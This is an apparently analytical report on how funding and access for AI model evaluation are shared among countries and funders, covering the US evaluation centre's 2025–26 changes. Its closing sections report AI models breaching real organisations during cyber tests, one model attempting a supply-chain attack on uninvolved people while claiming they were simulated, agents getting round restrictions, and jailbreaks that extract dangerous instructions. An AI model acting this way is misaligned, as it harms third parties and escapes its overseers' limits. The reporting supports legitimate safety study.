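Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs 1, and b, which measures how much a country values the good, is 10 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C.

An extra unit is worth b/G to a country, so A keeps paying until 10/G = 1, at 10 units. Another unit is then worth only 0.4 to B and 0.3 to C, so neither pays anything. A bears the whole cost and gets 10/17, or 59%, of the benefit from each extra unit.

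Ten units is also too few. One more would cost 1 and be worth 1.7 to the three countries together. As a group they would do best at 17 units, where the combined value of another unit, 17/G, equals its cost of 1. No country buys the other seven units, because each unit is worth less than 1 to any single country.

Now suppose A elects a government with little interest in evaluation, and A's b falls to 2. B can no longer rely on A, so it supplies four units itself, the point at which 4/G = 1.

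| | A | B | C | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: payment** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Before: net benefit** | 13.0 | 9.2 | 6.9 | |
| **After: payment** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **After: net benefit** | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.2 | |

B replaces only 40% of what A used to supply, because it buys just what it wants for itself, regardless of how much C loses.

B also ends up worse off than C, which cares less about evaluation and pays nothing. If B could convince C that it would never pay, C would supply three units and B's net benefit would be 4.4 instead of 1.5. So B and C each have a reason to wait and see whether someone else pays. The formula doesn't include time, but in practice the supply could stay near zero while they wait.

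The example exaggerates how little the smaller countries pay, because it ignores what economists call income effects. A country that gets ten units of evaluation for free is effectively richer, and may spend some of the saving on more evaluation. Olson and Zeckhauser found that income effects make the burden less uneven, but the larger country still tends to pay more than its share.

They also note, as an exception, that a country in extreme danger may not cut its own effort at all when an ally does more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised. A frightening enough AI incident might have a similar effect on governments, at least for a while.

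### What happens when funders already share the cost

B, which had been paying nothing, replaced only 40% of A's contribution. Funders who already contribute can replace a much larger share, because they can move money from their other causes.

Suppose three foundations with budgets of 45, 40 and 35 each divide their money between evaluation and other causes. A foundation's satisfaction is its own spending on other causes multiplied by the three foundations' total spending on evaluation. Each foundation does best when its spending on other causes equals that total, so the three give 15, 10 and 5 to evaluation. Evaluation receives 30, and each foundation has 30 left for other causes.

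If 4 moves from the richest foundation to the poorest, the budgets become 41, 40 and 39, and the foundations give 11, 10 and 9, which still adds up to 30. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proved that this holds even if the contributors have different preferences. Each contributor's spending on other things depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good, so adding up all the budgets gives one equation in which only total income appears. In the example the equation is 120 − G = 3G, so G is 30 whoever holds the money.

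The same reasoning implies that government funding can leave the total unchanged. Suppose a government taxes each foundation 4 and gives evaluators the 12 it collects. The foundations cut their contributions to 11, 6 and 1, so evaluators still get 30 in total. Economists call this complete crowding out.

Money from outside the group raises total funding, but by less than the amount given. If a new funder gives 12 without taking it from the foundations, the foundations cut their own giving from 30 to 21, so the total rises only to 33. When that funder leaves, the foundations replace 9 of the 12. If the richest foundation stops funding evaluation instead, the other two raise their combined giving from 15 to 25, replacing two-thirds of what it gave.

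These figures come from a formula chosen for convenience, and real funders could replace much more or much less. But the figures show that the largest-supplier test can overstate the damage from a funder's departure, because it assumes no replacement.

Warr's result requires that everyone affected was already contributing and that nobody loses more than they used to give. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that larger transfers can change who contributes and so change the total. The result also does not extend directly to several separate public goods. Evaluation arguably consists of several, since a funder who cares about biological weapons may have no interest in testing chatbots in Kiswahili.

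Transfers can even help everyone if they involve countries or people who contribute nothing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a case in which only one of three people contributes, and each of the other two gives that person $1. The contributor, now $2 richer, buys more of the public good. If the extra is worth more than $1 to each of the others, all three are better off. Countries without a testing body might get more by paying towards AISI's work than by setting up tiny institutes of their own. But they would need some assurance that Britain wouldn't cut its own spending by the same amount, as country A would in the worked example.

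Replacement also depends on the other funders still having their money. Open Philanthropy, for example, became more selective after FTX collapsed.

### How contributions combine

So far every unit has counted equally, whoever supplied it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other ways contributions can combine. Sometimes only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough. In other cases only the smallest counts, as with a sea wall, where the lowest stretch determines how much protection the whole wall gives.

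When only the best effort counts and the values are the original 10, 4 and 3, A may supply ten units while the others supply nothing. Another stable outcome is that B supplies four and A supplies nothing. A's net benefit is then 13.9, compared with 13.0 from buying its own ten units. The country that cares most may therefore settle for a poorer version that another country has paid for. Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be worse for goods of this kind. A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of a system for deflecting an asteroid. Each country able to build one might gain more than it would cost, but its leaders would still rather have another country pay.

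When the smallest contribution sets the total, no country gains by supplying more than the least interested one. C stops at three units, so A and B do too. The joint optimum would be about 5.7 units, since each further unit now costs 3. If all three countries had a b of 5, each could supply five units and they would reach the joint optimum, because none could rely on the others' work. This is why Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be milder for these goods. But the other suppliers can't make up for a withdrawal. If A's b falls to 2, A will supply at most two units, and anything extra from B or C is wasted.

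Some goods are worth nothing until contributions reach a threshold. Suppose a secure test laboratory costs 12 and is worth 10 to country A, 4 to country B and 3 to country C. No country would build it alone, but together they could, because it is worth 17 to them in total. If its value to A falls to 2, the total falls to 9, which is less than the laboratory costs, so they would not build it.

The table collects these results. A "stable" supply is one that no country would want to change on its own.

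| How contributions combine | Stable supply while A's b is 10 | Stable supply after it falls to 2 | Similar evaluation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 10 | 4 | Searching for prompts that break a model's safeguards |
| Only the best counts | 10 or 4 | 4, 3 or 2 | Building one very hard test, such as Zero Energy |
| Only the smallest counts | At most 3 | At most 2 | Keeping copies of a model without safeguards secure |
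| Nothing below a cost of 12 | Laboratory possible | Laboratory impossible | Assembling a cleared team and a secure facility |

Many real tasks lie between these types. The economist Todd Sandler uses "weaker-link" for goods where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still help. Checking the models of all the frontier developers is a weaker-link task. The model that nobody has tested may be the most dangerous, but testing the others is still useful.

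The search for ways around a model's safeguards is probably the easiest work to replace. If AISI stopped, ten smaller teams could each try different prompts and combine what they found, provided they had access. They couldn't replace a five-month project like Zero Energy by each doing a tenth of it. And if one team let a copy of a model without safeguards leak, the other nine couldn't undo the leak, however careful they were.

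### Side benefits and the threat to leave

Countries also contribute to shared goods because they get something for themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser mention Portugal, which raised troops in the 1960s to suppress the independence movement in Angola. Portugal raised them for its own purposes, but they may also have strengthened NATO. Such private benefits spread the burden more evenly and increase the total contribution. Allies that distrust each other may even contribute more, because each wants its own forces.

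The same may be true of evaluation. A British government that fully trusted American testers would have less reason to pay for AISI. Britain also gets private benefits from AISI, such as its unpublished findings. Developers benefit privately from giving access, since outside testers find embarrassing flaws before customers do and make it easier to tell regulators that the company is responsible. A supplier may leave when these benefits disappear, even if the public still needs the work as much as before.

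A supplier can also threaten to leave in order to make others contribute. In the worked example, if A could irrevocably commit to supplying nothing, B would supply four units. A's net benefit would rise slightly, from 13.0 to 13.9, while B's would fall from 9.2 to 1.5. But B knows that if it supplied four units, A would want to add six more, so B can ignore the threat unless A finds a way to make the commitment binding.

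Olson and Zeckhauser thought that large allies generally bargain from weakness. A large country values the alliance's forces more than a small one does, so it loses more by carrying out a threat to withhold its own. It also has less to gain, because a small ally can't add much. And if the small ally fell to the common enemy, the enemy would grow stronger.

The argument changes if the supplier can exclude particular users. Suppose A can keep its ten units from B and C, and they can't share with each other. B would buy four units on its own and get a net benefit of 1.5, compared with 9.2 if A let it use the ten. B would pay A up to 7.7 for access. C would pay up to 6.6, and together they would more than cover A's costs.

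Developers have leverage over evaluators because they control access to their models. A developer can refuse one evaluator and keep using the model itself, so it would lose much less by carrying out its threat than a country would by disbanding its army. A government that controls what its companies may share has similar leverage over foreign testers. This leverage is limited because a company that wants a respected outsider to vouch for its model has few to choose from, and an evaluator such as METR can also threaten to leave.

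Some of the old alliance logic still applies here. If the United States withheld a model from British testers who would have found a serious flaw in it, the flaw might harm Americans too.

### NATO then and now

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 NATO members, using 1964 defence budgets. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of an economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. This was statistically significant, and data for 1960 gave a stronger correlation of 0.64. Portugal was the most obvious exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest rate of spending, at 7.7%.

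This is modest evidence because it covers only 14 countries. The United States also had military commitments worldwide, so some of its spending would have happened without NATO.

Olson and Zeckhauser's comparison with NATO's shared infrastructure is more persuasive. The members negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay for facilities such as pipelines and supply depots. By their figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and paid about 74% of their military budgets, but only 37% of the infrastructure costs. Countries with larger national incomes tended to pay a smaller share of that income toward infrastructure (the correlation was −0.54). The same countries faced the same enemy in both cases, but they divided the infrastructure costs by a different rule. That rule may not explain all of the difference, because the facilities were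 in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them.

The worked example shows why such a rule helps. Suppose A goes on paying for the first ten units, and the three countries split the cost of any further unit in proportion to their b. A then pays 59% of each further unit, B 24% and C 18%. All three would vote for 17 units, and all would be better off than before. If they instead split the cost of all 17 units this way, B and C would be worse off than when A paid for ten, so they would probably refuse.

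Sandler and his co-authors found that the link between a NATO member's size and its defense spending weakened after the late 1960s, when the alliance began to rely more on conventional forces. Nuclear deterrence protects every member at once, while a tank division mostly protects the place where it is stationed. A country that wants conventional protection therefore has more reason to pay for it itself.

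In 2014 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2% of GDP on defence within a decade, a level only three of them had reached. NATO estimates that every member with armed forces spent at least 2% in 2025. Poland spent about 4.5% and Lithuania about 4%, compared with about 3.2% for the United States. Germany, the alliance's second-largest economy, spent about 2.4%. At the Hague summit in June 2025, the allies set a new target of 5% of GDP by 2035, including 3.5% for core defence.

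Lithuania spends a larger share on defence than the United States. Size alone would not predict this, but Olson and Zeckhauser's theory is about how much a country values the good, and countries near Russia have had good reason to value defence more since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American presidents had also been asking Europeans for decades to pay more, and President Trump went further by casting doubt on whether the United States would defend allies who didn't. European members and Canada raised the share they spent only slightly between 2014 and 2022, and most of the increase came in the three years after the invasion. The 2014 spending target therefore did much less by itself than the war and Trump's threats did later. It isn't possible to say how much of the increase came from each of those two, because both pushed in the same direction. For evaluation, this suggests that other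 countries can raise their spending a great deal when they are frightened and doubt the main supplier.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter decides what the good is worth to each player. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, put players in pairs and had one contribute after the other. In the version where only the larger contribution counted, each unit cost 82 cents. The first unit was worth $1 to each player, and each further unit was worth five cents less than the one before.

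A player who had to pay alone would buy four units, since the fourth was worth 85 cents and the fifth only 80. That player would earn 42 cents after costs, while the other would earn $3.70 without contributing. A selfish player who moves first should therefore contribute nothing and leave the second player to pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer found that free riding was indeed greatest in this version, and least when only the smaller contribution counted.

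*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a direct test of Warr's result. The experimenters unexpectedly moved income between members of a group, making incomes more equal in some cases and less equal in others. As Warr's result predicts, the group's total contribution didn't change. But members who lost income cut their contributions by less than the theory predicts, and those who gained income raised theirs by less, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. If a funder left altogether, the remaining funders would still raise their contributions too little, but nothing would offset the shortfall, so there would be less money.

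In a third experiment, Tavoni, Dannenberg, Kallis and Löschel (2011) put students in groups of six and gave them €40 each. Each group had to contribute a threshold total of €120 to a common account over ten rounds. If it failed, its members faced a 50% chance of losing all the money they had left. The experimenters fixed the contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three people paid €4 a round and were left with €28, while the other three paid nothing and kept their €40.

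Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal ones, but with so few groups that gap could easily be luck. When players could make non-binding announcements of what they intended to give, the unequal groups did much better. Six of them succeeded, along with seven equal groups. In the successful groups, the richer players tended to signal early that they would give more.

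The players in these experiments were spending small sums the experimenters had given them, and they knew the rules exactly. A finance minister has to justify the spending to voters and doesn't know where the threshold is.

### Does cooperation need a dominant power?

Political scientists and economists have debated since the 1970s whether countries can keep up shared goods without one dominant country. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that they can't. He blamed the length and depth of the Great Depression partly on the lack of a leading country to keep its markets open, go on lending abroad and rescue banks in a panic. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which could, was unwilling to take over.

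Robert Keohane, a political scientist, disagreed in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that a dominant country makes it easier to set up international institutions, but argued that once they exist, they give governments information about each other and make agreements easier to reach and cheating easier to notice. Members may therefore keep them going after the founder declines, because creating new ones would be harder.

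Duncan Snidal's *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) disputed the assumption that smaller countries can't act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the underlying point that part of a group can often gain from providing a good even if nobody else contributes. Snidal added that a dominant country may use its power to make others contribute, so its decline isn't necessarily bad for them.

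In the worked example, Kindleberger's conclusion follows if B and C can't make a binding deal, and Keohane's and Snidal's follows if they can. After A loses interest, B acting alone supplies four units. With a deal, B and C will want seven, because an extra unit is worth 7/G to the two of them. B could contribute 5.5 and C 1.5, and both would be better off than if B acted alone. The deal raises replacement from 40% to 70%.

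Kindleberger's evidence comes mainly from one catastrophe, which had several other causes, and both countries that might have led were in trouble at the same time. Keohane seems closer to right about evaluation budgets and shared methods. Government institutes already have a network and have run joint tests, so Britain, Japan and the others wouldn't have to start cooperating from scratch. But an agreement among the remaining suppliers only helps if they can buy what the one that withdrew used to supply, and British, Japanese and Kenyan testers couldn't get access to a model that an American company had decided to withhold just by agreeing among themselves.

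### Where the theory fits AI badly

In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, every country wants more defence, but a developer may well want less evaluation, because a bad result could delay a product worth billions. Its benefit b from some tests is effectively negative, and it gives access only because it expects something else in return, such as better security or less pressure from regulators. The theory would then wrongly predict that the company with the most dangerous model would supply the most access.

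The theory also ignores where money comes from, which matters in evaluation. If a developer replaced a foundation as METR's main funder, METR could run as many tests as before, but readers would have less reason to trust the results. Fully replacing the lost funding could therefore still leave much less useful evidence than before.

The suppliers in the model know how much evaluation is worth to them. Real governments have to guess, and a test that finds nothing looks like a waste of money until an AI system does something terrible. So governments probably supply even less evaluation than the model predicts in quiet years, and much more just after an incident. Specialists need work between incidents, so they may not be available when governments want to hire them.

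Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that no country considers how others will react to its contribution, which they thought was roughly true of NATO's main forces. This is much less true of AI, because a handful of companies and governments supply most of the access, negotiate with each other directly, and can see what the others offer. A developer might hold back access because it expects a rival to do the same, or offer more in the hope of preventing a law.

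Finally, in the example, B supplies its four units as soon as A stops. In reality, a government that decided to replace AISI's cyber tests would first have to hire people, get security clearances for some of them and build a network. Zero Energy took even an existing team five months. A government could prepare by paying for a second team while the main supplier is still there, but B has no reason to pay until A stops.

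## The United States evaluation centre in 2025 and 2026

In the worked example, country A withdrew by stopping its payments. The US government still funds its evaluation centre, and President Trump has asked Congress to give it more money. But since early 2025 the centre has lost staff, two directors, most of its freedom to publish and some of its independence from the White House.

### From safety institute to CAISI

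The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, and published the results.

In February 2025, a month into Trump's second term, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. The AI institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were still on probation and easy to dismiss. NIST dismissed about 70 people in early March, far fewer than staff had feared. Others took the administration's government-wide resignation offers. It is unclear how many of those who left worked on AI.

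In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. It would concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and help resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies. Its remit was narrower, but still included the tests of dangerous capabilities that other governments had most reason to care about.

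The centre's best-known reports after that were about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models.

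### Two directors in three months

The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April 2026 after four days. He lost the job when officials realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. After that, candidates from AI companies, who already faced a large pay cut, also had to consider that they might lose the job within a week because of where they had worked.

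Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned in July. The administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described the appointment as temporary from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

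### The halt in publication

In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the web. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, says that White House officials ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on testing. The removal didn't cancel the agreements, but it made it harder for outsiders to find out which companies had one.

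Trump signed the order on 2 June. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted testing to put more weight on security. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

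The halt was partial. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published it. It also published results for Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model it had tested with AISI. Either the June instruction allowed exceptions or officials relaxed it for a time.

The centre may still have been able to write about both models because they have open weights, so outsiders could test them anyway. The administration may also have been more willing to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese products than those of American ones. Nobody in the administration has publicly confirmed either explanation.

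The original reason for the halt became less convincing over the summer. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that by early August the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but hadn't disclosed what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to ask how the administration decided when to limit access to a model. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says members of Congress also began asking that month why the centre's reports had stopped. In November, AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

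In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She set a new deadline of 6 November but had no easy way to enforce it, because her party was in the minority.

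### The move towards the White House

By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. If the centre has about 30 people, it would lose a tenth of its staff and a much larger share of its leadership.

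A Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

AP reported on 8 November, citing two former officials, that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement needs no vote in Congress and no public order, so outsiders can't easily tell who is in charge. If the centre drops a test, they may not know whether Raman, Cairncross or Kratsios made the decision.

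### What continued

The centre continued testing models. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that testing and research were proceeding as usual. The Wall Street Journal's sources gave a similar account in June, and the Kimi K3 results support both accounts. The evidence for the autumn is weaker, because AP reported departures from the centre but not how many people left or what they worked on.

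The centre therefore kept most of what it needs to test a model, including access, money and a respected technical team, but lost much of its authority to tell the public what it found. A measure of dependence based on budgets would not show this withdrawal.

The centre's influence inside the government was already weak. In June the administration restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. Transformer reports that officials had briefed Fall on what the technology could do and that his staff seem to have tested it days earlier, but that their findings had little effect on the decision. The White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a project launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, although the Commerce Department took part, according to NDTV.

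No law set out the centre's duties, so officials could replace its director, change its name and stop its reports without any action by Congress. A law establishing the centre would make it harder to abolish, but would have prevented the June halt only if it also required the centre to publish.

### The money on offer

The table compares the centre's funding for 2026 with the president's request for 2027 and two proposals in Congress. The last column shows how many technical posts each amount would fund if none of it were spent on computing power, using the Institute for Progress's assumption of $350,000 per post.

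| Source of the figure | Amount a year | Posts it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10m | 29 |
| Appropriation for 2026 plus half of the two-year loan | About $15m | 43 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m | 57 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27m | 77 |
| Withdrawn amendment to the Act | $100m | 286 |

The centre could lose a third of its funding even if Congress repeats the $10m appropriation. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, and if nothing replaces it, funding will fall from about $15m to $10m.

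The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the centre into law and authorise $20m a year for it from 2027 to 2032. This is less than the president requested because, according to Transformer, House rules prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20m insufficient. He proposed $100m, more than the $84m that the Institute for Progress estimated for a fully equipped centre, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of critical technical experts the centre could hire, Roll Call reports. With the cap in place, extra money might not help the centre hire many more of the people who are hardest to find. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, and its Republican chairman said he wanted a higher figure too. Procedure and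 timing seem to be holding the centre back in Congress more than opposition is.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. The draft federal bill on licensed auditors, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100m, keep the centre in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, and put it in charge of licensing.

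### A bill that would use the NSA instead

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make testing compulsory but give the job to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

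According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The bill would therefore solve the problem of authority but not the shortage of staff. If eight developers each submitted a model in the same month and the NSA had enough specialists to review five, the other three developers could deploy their models without a finished review.

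The NSA has cleared staff and deep knowledge of hacking, so it is a sensible choice for part of this work. But it is secretive, so the public would probably learn even less from its tests than from CAISI's. Congress could reduce this problem by having CAISI publish an unclassified summary of each review.

### Where things stood in December

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies and how the administration has handled technology. Trahan was rewriting another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add more reporting of safety incidents, and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

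The new Congress meets in January, and any bill the old one hasn't passed by then will lapse. The AI Security and Innovation Act would need a new committee vote, and Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce their bill. Trump can still veto bills, so the Democrats' most immediate power will be to subpoena documents, which Lofgren has so far had to request by letter.

### Two readings of the move

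Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work, and that officials will change or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that such important decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The centre was never fully independent, since it has always been part of a department run by the president's appointees. But NIST has a long reputation for technical neutrality, and people will be less ready to trust a report from political advisers.

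Other people think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because distance from the White House did little to help the centre in June, when it tested a model and the people making the decision largely ignored the results. Three officials who work alongside Kratsios and Cairncross would at least be more likely to be present when decisions are made.

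Both sides could be right, because the centre could have more influence on officials while telling the public less. Some details should stay secret, but AISI regularly publishes summaries of similar work, so security doesn't require almost complete silence.

On the evidence up to December, the critics have the stronger case. The public reports had stopped, the centre still lacked a permanent director, and the extra money and influence were still only hoped for. But the reported move was less than two months old, and those benefits would take longer to appear. A respected permanent director and a budget of $27m or more would be good evidence for the optimists' view, especially if the centre started publishing again.

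OpenAI also wants a stronger centre, and lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power. The company has relevant expertise, but also a stake in the outcome. It has worked with the centre for years and may prefer it to an unfamiliar security agency that could delay its products.

### What other countries lost

Other countries lost least in the evaluation of Chinese open-weight models, because the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results came out after the June halt and well-equipped institutes could run their own tests. Countries without a testing body depended more on the reports. For example, a health ministry considering GLM-5.2 could learn from CAISI that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. If such reports don't resume, the ministry will have to rely on AISI, independent evaluators or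 the developer.

The loss is harder to measure for American models, because the centre had published little about them since 2024. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. Foreign governments were therefore already getting most of their public information about these models from Britain and the companies, and mainly lost the chance of a second opinion.

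That second opinion would have been most valuable in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. AISI couldn't test the models without access to them, and the American centre, which might have had access, wasn't publishing its evaluations. Other governments couldn't rely on one institute to replace the other, because the White House had influence over both.

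Britain is in a better position than most countries because AISI and the American centre have agreed to share research and testing, so it may still receive findings that the public doesn't. A country with no such agreement gets nothing from an unpublished report, even if the American centre tests as many models as before. The findings were close to a public good before the halt, but the US government can now choose who receives them.

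Private sharing also makes the findings harder to check. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so foreign readers had reason to be sceptical when it reported that DeepSeek's models were worse than American ones. But they could read the report and compare it with other tests. If an American official tells an ally in a private meeting that a Chinese model is dangerous, the ally has to trust the official, ask for the evidence or pay for its own test.

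## The interruptions of access to models in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the American centre could still test models but published little about them. Other evaluators were free to publish but at times had no model to test. Between June and October, the US government and two developers interrupted work with leading models four times.

| | Who decided | Reason given | Length | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
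| **June export restriction** | The US government, after which Anthropic took the models offline everywhere | A way round the models' safeguards | About 18 days | All use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including outside tests |
| **Anthropic's halt** | Anthropic | Its models had breached real organisations during tests | Several weeks from 23 July | External tests of hacking ability |
| **OpenAI's pause** | OpenAI | Its agents had got round restrictions | From late September, probably over by November | Tests in which its most capable models use tools |
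| **Britain** | Anthropic and, reportedly, the White House | The United States should review new models first | 17 days between the press reports of its loss and its return | AISI's pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, and perhaps others |

### The June export restriction

In June the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. It used export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those already in the United States. The ban covered foreign employees of American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting in Russian. Those employees presumably include some who test models.

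One peer said in a House of Lords debate on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. A British minister confirmed in the same debate that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans. The short notice may explain why, since a company can hardly check every customer's nationality in that time. The models stayed offline for about 18 days.

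Minval Politika reports that the US government acted after finding a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. One of the peers complained that the White House had gone from no regulation of AI to "100% control". Another saw no hidden agenda and pointed out that American companies had lost access to the models too. That is weak evidence against a hidden agenda, because the order itself applied only to foreigners.

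AISI missed less than other outsiders because it had tested both models before release. A third peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards in those tests, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but didn't address the rest of the claim. If the peer was right, a foreign tester had warned Anthropic about this kind of weakness before the US government acted on one.

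Unless Anthropic made private exceptions, the main loss was probably that outsiders couldn't check during those 18 days whether it had fixed the jailbreak.

The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that American measures should not discriminate against partners. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A British model might keep a hospital's software running if Washington cut off an American one again. But it would not help AISI's tests, because AISI needs access to the American models to find out how dangerous they are.

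British officials expected another interruption. Minval Politika says the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

### When the tests themselves became dangerous

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July. A week later it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says the company halted the evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

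The AISI cyber test in which agents acted against real people took place the same month. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models and that AISI changed its evaluation protocols as a result. The models attacked websites and tried to introduce malicious code, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

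AISI staff later investigated the part Mythos 5 had played. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. The attack targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. The investigators re-created the test in a simulation and observed the model's actions and reasoning.

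Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the investigators asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

These findings are a good reason to pause cyber tests. Telling a model which targets are off limits probably isn't enough alone to make a test safe if the model may attack people it has itself described as real. The test environment has to contain the model, and in July neither Anthropic nor AISI could rely on theirs to do so.

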